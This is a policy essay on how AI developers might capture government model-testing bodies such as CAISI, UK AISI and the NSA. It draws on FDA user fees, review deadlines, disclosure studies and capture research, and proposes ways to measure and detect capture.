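Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its reviews, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Companies later withdrew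 for safety reasons 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference, about one extra withdrawal per 270 drugs, is too small to show that the fees made reviewers lenient.

A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. The industry has more influence when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years, because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies beforehand. The terms can reflect what the companies want to fund. Until 2002, for example, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

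The government could have sped up reviews with taxpayers' money. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster as it hired more staff, and that the source of the funding made little difference.

An industry fee would be riskier in AI because so few companies would pay it. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, and the body would lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped training frontier models. A fixed levy set by Congress would still be safer than letting developers hire their own evaluators, who Sexton warns could become "rubber stamps". The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself.

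### What happens when time runs out

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. After that, the developer could release the model even if the review was unfinished.

Suppose the NSA has 20 evaluators and a thorough review takes 300 evaluator-days. A 30-day period with 22 working days gives the team 440 evaluator-days, enough to review one model. The extension raises that to 880, enough for two. If four developers submit models at the same time, the reviews require 1,200. Even with the extension, the team can either give each model about 73% of the work it needs or finish two reviews and let the other two models be released before their reviews are complete. A developer that knew this would have a reason to submit its model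 when the agency was busiest.

OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar rule. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule is weakest when CAISI is short of staff, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The American AI Security Act includes an extension, but still grants permission automatically when the extension runs out.

American drug law once worked in much the same way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Merrell complained to her superiors, but she held out until the danger became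 known and the company withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each drug before it could be sold. Kelsey's case shows that a reviewer can resist pressure under a weak law, but she could do so only because she was able to restart the 60 days. An AI law should at least pause the review deadline while a developer is late in providing files or model access.

The FDA's deadlines since 1992 are milder, because a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. Even so, they seem to have affected its decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA began approving many drugs just before the new deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

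| Later problem | Odds compared with other approvals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges run from a slight increase in withdrawals to an enormous one because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA officials challenged the study's data in the same journal and disputed the link, which Carpenter and his colleagues defended. Carpenter and three other co-authors found the same pattern in a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which also covered safety alerts.

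Another objection is that difficult applications may take reviewers until the deadline and also cause more problems later, even if nobody rushes. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, shows that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times had more serious side effects. This makes difficulty less likely to be the whole explanation, since it is hard to see why difficult drugs would finish review just before a holiday.

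Cohen and her co-authors attribute the surges to officials' wish to finish pending work, not to industry influence, so hasty review is not capture in itself. But the companies helped bring about the 1992 deadlines by agreeing to pay fees in return for faster decisions. An AI developer that lobbied for a short deadline and a small testing budget could get weak tests without contacting an evaluator.

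The pressure would be greater under the American AI Security Act than at the FDA, because an NSA evaluator who runs out of time loses the power to hold the model back, while a drug reviewer can still refuse approval or ask for more evidence.

Abolishing deadlines would have its own drawbacks. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster drug reviews brought benefits equivalent to at least 140,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs later withdrawn. Sexton notes that frontier models appear every few months, while agencies like the FDA can take years. Officials who could hold back a model indefinitely could also favour its rivals without ever having to justify doing so.

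A legislature could keep the deadline but allow the testing body to delay the model's release for another fixed period only if it published its reasons. Any further delay would need approval from a senior official outside the body. Political influence would still be possible, but there would be a record of who had used it.

### Who publishes the findings

OpenAI's blueprint would leave it to developers to disclose CAISI's findings and their own responses. Drug companies with a similar choice have disclosed little of what the FDA found. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and for many years it kept these letters confidential. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015), Peter Lurie, Harinder Chahal and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters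 with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Overall, their announcements included only 14% of the FDA's 687 statements about problems. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

The FDA staff had an interest in showing that companies were less candid than the agency, but others could check their count against the documents. The study is good evidence that the duty to publish should fall on the testing body. Publication would make a bad finding more damaging to a developer, and so more tempting to suppress, but would also make suppression easier to detect.

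Some findings would still have to stay secret. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file a complete version of their own reports with a regulator, and that someone be appointed to settle disputes over redactions. The same arrangement could work for test results. Sexton asks for evaluations to be "as transparent as practicable", which would let officials who may prefer secrecy decide how much to publish. Neither MeriTalk's nor New Jersey 101.5's coverage of the American AI Security Act mentions a duty to publish, and the NSA is unlikely to publish results voluntarily. The Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, would write the detailed regulations.

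### Who can appeal

A right of appeal would protect developers from the kind of sudden order that Anthropic received in June. Under the European Commission's regulation, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's file without redactions. The EU's top court can then cancel or change the fine.

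But appeals usually push a testing body toward leniency, because a developer will appeal against a delay, while members of the public may not even know that a lenient decision exists. Suppose a body delays five of 20 models in a year, the developers appeal against every delay, and each appeal takes 60 days of staff time. The appeals would take 300 days, as much as a full review in the NSA example, and the body could avoid them by clearing all 20 models. A body short of staff might start to clear the doubtful cases.

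The EU has a partial remedy. If a company that builds products on a model complains about the model's developer, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the resulting case. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would give a public-interest group the stronger right to go to court itself. Making decisions temporary and reversible, as Sexton suggests, would also help, because a developer has less reason to fight a delay that will soon expire, and the testing body can reverse a clearance it regrets.

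Developers can also weaken a test by persuading the testing body to change its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that American agencies normally have to publish a proposed change to a binding rule, invite comments and give reasons, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out. If the process were required, developers would send most of the comments, but opponents could at least see what they had asked for.

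### How compulsion affects each route

| Route of capture | Effect of compulsion | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to withdraw access | Reduces it, if the law specifies the access | METR and Redwood's account of drafting their report; the European Commission's access rules, with no completed evaluation reported | Moderate that the threat matters; none yet that compulsion removes it |
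| Pressure to soften or hide a finding | Increases it if the verdict can delay release; less so with access alone | Laffont and Tirole's model; German banks that understated risk when it determined their capital | Strong for banks, untested for AI |
| Hope of a job with a developer | Probably increases it, since a favour is worth more | Patent examiners and credit analysts were lenient; SEC lawyers mostly were not | Mixed |
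| Shared outlook from daily contact | May increase it as the relationship becomes permanent; voluntary testers face it too | Interviews with bank supervisors in New York; Irving's recollections | Weak |
| Too much information | Increases it if an unfinished review means release | Wagner's legal analysis; worked examples | Weak |
| Short deadlines | Increases the risk of hasty clearance; capture only if industry shaped the deadline | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, and two later studies | Moderate for drugs, disputed by FDA officials |
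| Industry funding | Depends on who sets the fee and whether it is renegotiated | Faster drug reviews, with little change in withdrawals | Weak |
| Developer control of what the public reads | Reduces it if the testing body must publish | Lurie and colleagues on drug companies' announcements | Strong for drugs, indirect for AI |
| Private lobbying of senior officials | Reduces it if a published procedure replaces informal orders | The June 2026 export controls | Weak: one case, in which political control fits better than capture |

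## What evidence would show that a testing body is captured

Studies of patent examiners, drug reviewers and banks can show that AI testers are at risk of capture, but not that developers have captured a particular testing body. Proving that would take evidence about the body's own decisions, but society has never agreed on which measurements or warning signs would identify capture, as Daniel Carpenter complains in an essay for ProMarket.

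### Three things to prove

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three requirements for a claim of capture. Critics must define the public interest clearly enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong. They must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry deliberately tried to cause this shift, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

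Carpenter and Moss call this the gold standard and accept that it may miss some real capture. The American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the market. Even there, they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the shift.

A company's hope that a testing body will take its side doesn't show that the body is captured. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only an interested observer's prediction. A similar email from an AI developer's lawyer wouldn't show what the testers did.

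Full proof of capture might look like this hypothetical case. A law requires a testing body to recommend a delay if more than 20% of novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model's help. In the first analysis, 24% succeed. The body then discards one batch of trials, which lowers the figure to 18%, and clears the model, although it had kept similar batches when it tested other developers' models. Emails show that the developer pressed for the change and hinted that its engineers would otherwise be less helpful. Without the emails, discarding the batch could be an honest decision about bad data.

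Real cases are harder to judge because they lack a rule like the 20% limit. Carpenter suggests using the statute as the measure of the public interest, but CAISI has no statute, and UK AISI's remit comes from ministers, who changed its focus in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would supply a benchmark for licensed evaluators, but that benchmark compares benefits with catastrophic risk, and two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

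It is also hard to show a shift without an agreed verdict. In Gujarat, researchers could compare the auditor's pollution figure with repeat readings. Critics who think a testing body should have failed a model often have only their own judgment to compare with its verdict, but they can still check whether the body is consistent. If it treats similar results differently depending on whose model it tested, at least some of its verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. This check would miss a body that was equally lenient with every developer.

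It is difficult to show that industry influence caused a testing body's decision, because developers and testers have good reasons to talk constantly. An engineer who complains that a test was unrealistic may be correcting a mistake or trying to protect a launch, and the complaint would sound the same either way. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same book, notes that few studies linking agencies' decisions to industry's wishes have ruled out other explanations, such as the public and the industry wanting the same thing.

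Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture. An evaluator who brought in a developer's assumptions, as Geoffrey Irving says he did, would count as captured only if companies had deliberately spread those assumptions for their own benefit. That requirement is sensible before accusing a company of wrongdoing, but it is too strict for designing a testing body, because a sincere bias can let a dangerous model through whether or not anyone planned it.

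### What experts suspect

Wei and colleagues conducted the main interview study of capture in AI policy in January and February 2024, with 17 interviews, including one group interview. They found people through lists of AI policy experts, relevant employers, web searches and personal referrals. They sought a range of backgrounds but contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Eleven interviews were with people in research or American civil society, four with people at European or British think tanks, and two with current or former congressional staff.

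The interviewers showed people a list of ways in which industry might influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
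| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold important facts or release favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor coverage or build ties with journalists | 7 |

Most of these experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, as David Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing, and only one mentioned the flood of documents that worries Wagner. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

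The counts record how many interviewees thought a channel was important. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. Some interviewees may have picked listed channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and because the sample was built partly on referrals, its members may share opinions. Leaving out developers' staff avoided self-serving denials but also excluded the people who know most about what the companies did. The American institute was just getting started, so the interviewees had no record of government tests to judge.

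The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but others wanted innovation, legal certainty or more power for communities. Someone who cares only about preventing harm may therefore see signs of capture in a verdict that someone who also values innovation considers balanced.

### What companies put on the record

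Researchers can observe some of the information companies give to government because American agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing supplementary attachments, copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that people had marked by hand in about 100 documents.

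Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Citing one's own work was common among all types of commenter. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for more than half of these citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

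Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but Wagner's concern is the total volume of material. The study can't test that well because it compares comments of equal length and leaves out attached reports. Trade associations also speak for companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

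The study doesn't measure how the comments affected agencies' decisions. It also covers only written comments on policy. When a developer's engineers tell an evaluator that a result on their model is misleading, the conversation doesn't go into a public file.

Press reports have a similar weakness. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. This is a useful catalogue of what companies reportedly do, but showing that any of it worked would require knowing what governments would have decided without it.

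### Conclusions that go too far

A list of evaluators who used to work for developers shows only that developers have an opportunity to influence tests, though critics sometimes treat it as proof of capture. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers responded to similar opportunities in opposite ways. *Law Proofing the Future* also infers an outcome from an opportunity when it argues from interest-group theory that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That prediction may be right, but it is not evidence that capture has occurred.

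Agreement with industry is also weak evidence of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found essentially no evidence of capture, as Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Every major group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Likewise, an AI tester that clears a model may be doing what hospitals and software companies want, as well as what the developer wants.

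An agency can also favour industry without being influenced by it. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine inspection in which political appointees measurably changed enforcement, beyond any influence from mining companies. If CAISI became more lenient after a change of director, a researcher would have to rule out a similar effect of the appointment before attributing the change to capture. Another chapter, by Nolan McCarty, shows that a regulator who has to get specialised information from companies may make decisions that favour them even while pursuing the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

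A single disaster is weak evidence of capture because good testers also make mistakes. If an honest, capable body has a 5% chance of missing a serious danger in each model, it has a 79% chance of missing at least one in 30 models. Investigators would have to find out why the body missed the danger. Running out of time would suggest that it needs more staff, while stopping a test because the developer complained would suggest capture.

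A single finding is weak evidence of whether a testing body is captured, so the body's defenders are wrong to treat one critical report as proof of independence. If an independent body found against 60% of models and a captured one against 30%, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of independence to only 67% after one adverse finding. After one favourable finding instead, that person should put the chance of capture at 64%.

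UK AISI has repeatedly reported problems with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which is better evidence that it isn't captured than a single critical report would be. How much better depends on the results it hasn't published. Even a captured body would probably publish some criticism, because nobody would value the approval of a tester that never found anything wrong.

### Signs that could be measured

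Researchers could look for patterns in a testing body's work without first agreeing on the right verdict for each model. Five such patterns would be worth recording:

| Sign | Pattern that suggests capture | Innocent explanation | Can outsiders calculate it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals on back-checks | Repeat tests find dangers that the first test missed, mostly at certain developers | The second team had more time or better tools | Only for models that anyone can download, if the test is also public |
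| Verdicts by evaluator's former employer | Evaluators find against their former employers less often than their colleagues do | They tested safer models | No |
| Changes between draft and final report | Findings disappear or soften after the developer comments | The draft was wrong or contained secrets | No, though METR and Redwood described theirs in general terms |
| Delay before publication | Bad results come out later than good ones | The developer needs time to fix a flaw | Partly; publication dates are public, but the dates of tests often aren't |
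| Dangers missed and later exposed | Misses cluster at the developers closest to the body | Popular models get more scrutiny after release | Partly; exposures are often public, but full lists of what testers cleared are not |

Honest errors in Gujarat's pollution readings could go in either direction, but testers of AI models miss abilities far more often than they record ones the model lacks. Most reversals on a back-check will therefore make the first test look too lenient, even if the testers were honest. Researchers should compare reversal rates between developers, or between groups of evaluators, instead of expecting errors in both directions.

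Draft reports would be among the most revealing records because they come closest to showing what the developer's comments changed. Two readers could score the severity of each finding in the versions before and after comments, without knowing which came first. If scores usually fell after the developer commented but not after other reviewers did, that would suggest capture. But a developer knows its own system best and will naturally point out errors that make it look bad, so someone would need to check whether its corrections were right.

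Outsiders can already work out a few publication delays. UK AISI published its account of the July 2026 incident at most a week after noticing the problem. This was quick, but the incident involved outside targets and may not be typical. For an ordinary evaluation, it is more useful to know whether the findings come out before customers start using the model.

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Anthropic's Fable 5 is an obvious case to examine for a danger CAISI may have missed, but outsiders don't know whether CAISI had tried anything like Amazon's technique. They also can't calculate how often CAISI missed a danger without a list of the models it has tested and the results.

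In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that an executive order set out criteria for measuring capture, and that a well-accepted index might make officials think harder about industry's influence. An index would help, but if a testing body's score depended on adverse findings, the body could improve its score by publishing dozens of trivial ones. The index should therefore count serious findings separately, and someone outside the body should decide which findings are serious.

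### Why 40 evaluations are too few

Even with full access to a testing body's files, researchers might not have enough cases to rule out chance. Suppose former employees of the tested company led 20 of a body's 40 evaluations and found against the company in 30% of them, while other evaluators led the other 20 and found against it in 60%. A gap that large would matter a great deal to the public.

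Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 20 evaluations in each group, the usual statistical test would detect this gap only about half the time. If the results matched the true rates exactly, with six adverse findings in one group and 12 in the other, that probability would be just under 6%, and the researcher would have to report no significant difference. Fisher's exact test, a stricter method often used for small samples, would detect the gap only about a third of the time.

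The even split assumed in the calculation is also optimistic. Under the one-year recusal rule for new federal recruits, former employees might lead only five of the 40 evaluations. Recusal protects the tests from bias but makes any remaining bias harder to detect.

| Evaluations available | Chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 60% |
|---|---|
| 40, with five led by former employees | Less than 25% |
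| 40, with 20 led by former employees | About 50% |
| 84, with 42 led by former employees | About 80% |
| 40, each judged by both a former employee and someone else | About 90% |

A testing body could therefore learn much more from the same 40 evaluations by having two people judge each set of results separately. The last row assumes that only the outsider finds against the model in 33% of cases, and only the former employee does in 3%. Because both judge the same evidence, differences between models no longer obscure differences between judges. The second person would only need to read the results, so the body wouldn't have to run the tests twice. That person would still miss any bias in how the first one ran the test, so some back-checks would still be needed.

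Even if former employees turned out to be more lenient, that wouldn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The body might have given them safer models, though it could prevent this by choosing evaluators at random from those without a current conflict. Researchers would also have to show that the company had done something to encourage the leniency. The body could add a second judge to those cases without waiting for that proof.

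None of this is possible unless the body keeps the right records from the start. For each evaluation, it should record:

- the version of the model, the number of attempts and the dates of the test;
- who ran the test and who judged the results, with their former employers and any job talks with developers;
- the provisional verdict, written before the developer sees it;
- the developer's comments and every later change to the report;
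- the results of back-checks and any dangers that others found afterwards.

Testing bodies in different countries could reach 84 evaluations sooner by using the same format and pooling their results. Most of the details could stay confidential, as long as someone outside the testing body could examine them and publish the totals.

It is hard to choose who should judge whether a testing body is captured. Carpenter thinks courts are poorly suited to deciding whether influence amounts to capture. Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within government, have the powers to trace industry influence, but he worries that they are too busy. He is also wary of universities because they depend on government and corporate money. That concern is acute in AI, where interviewees in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues named academic capture as an important channel of industry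 influence. An inspector general could do the work if given a dedicated budget and could borrow statisticians who have no funding from AI developers.

Records of verdicts should begin while testing is still voluntary. Researchers would need those earlier verdicts to show that a compulsory testing law had shifted later ones in developers' favour.
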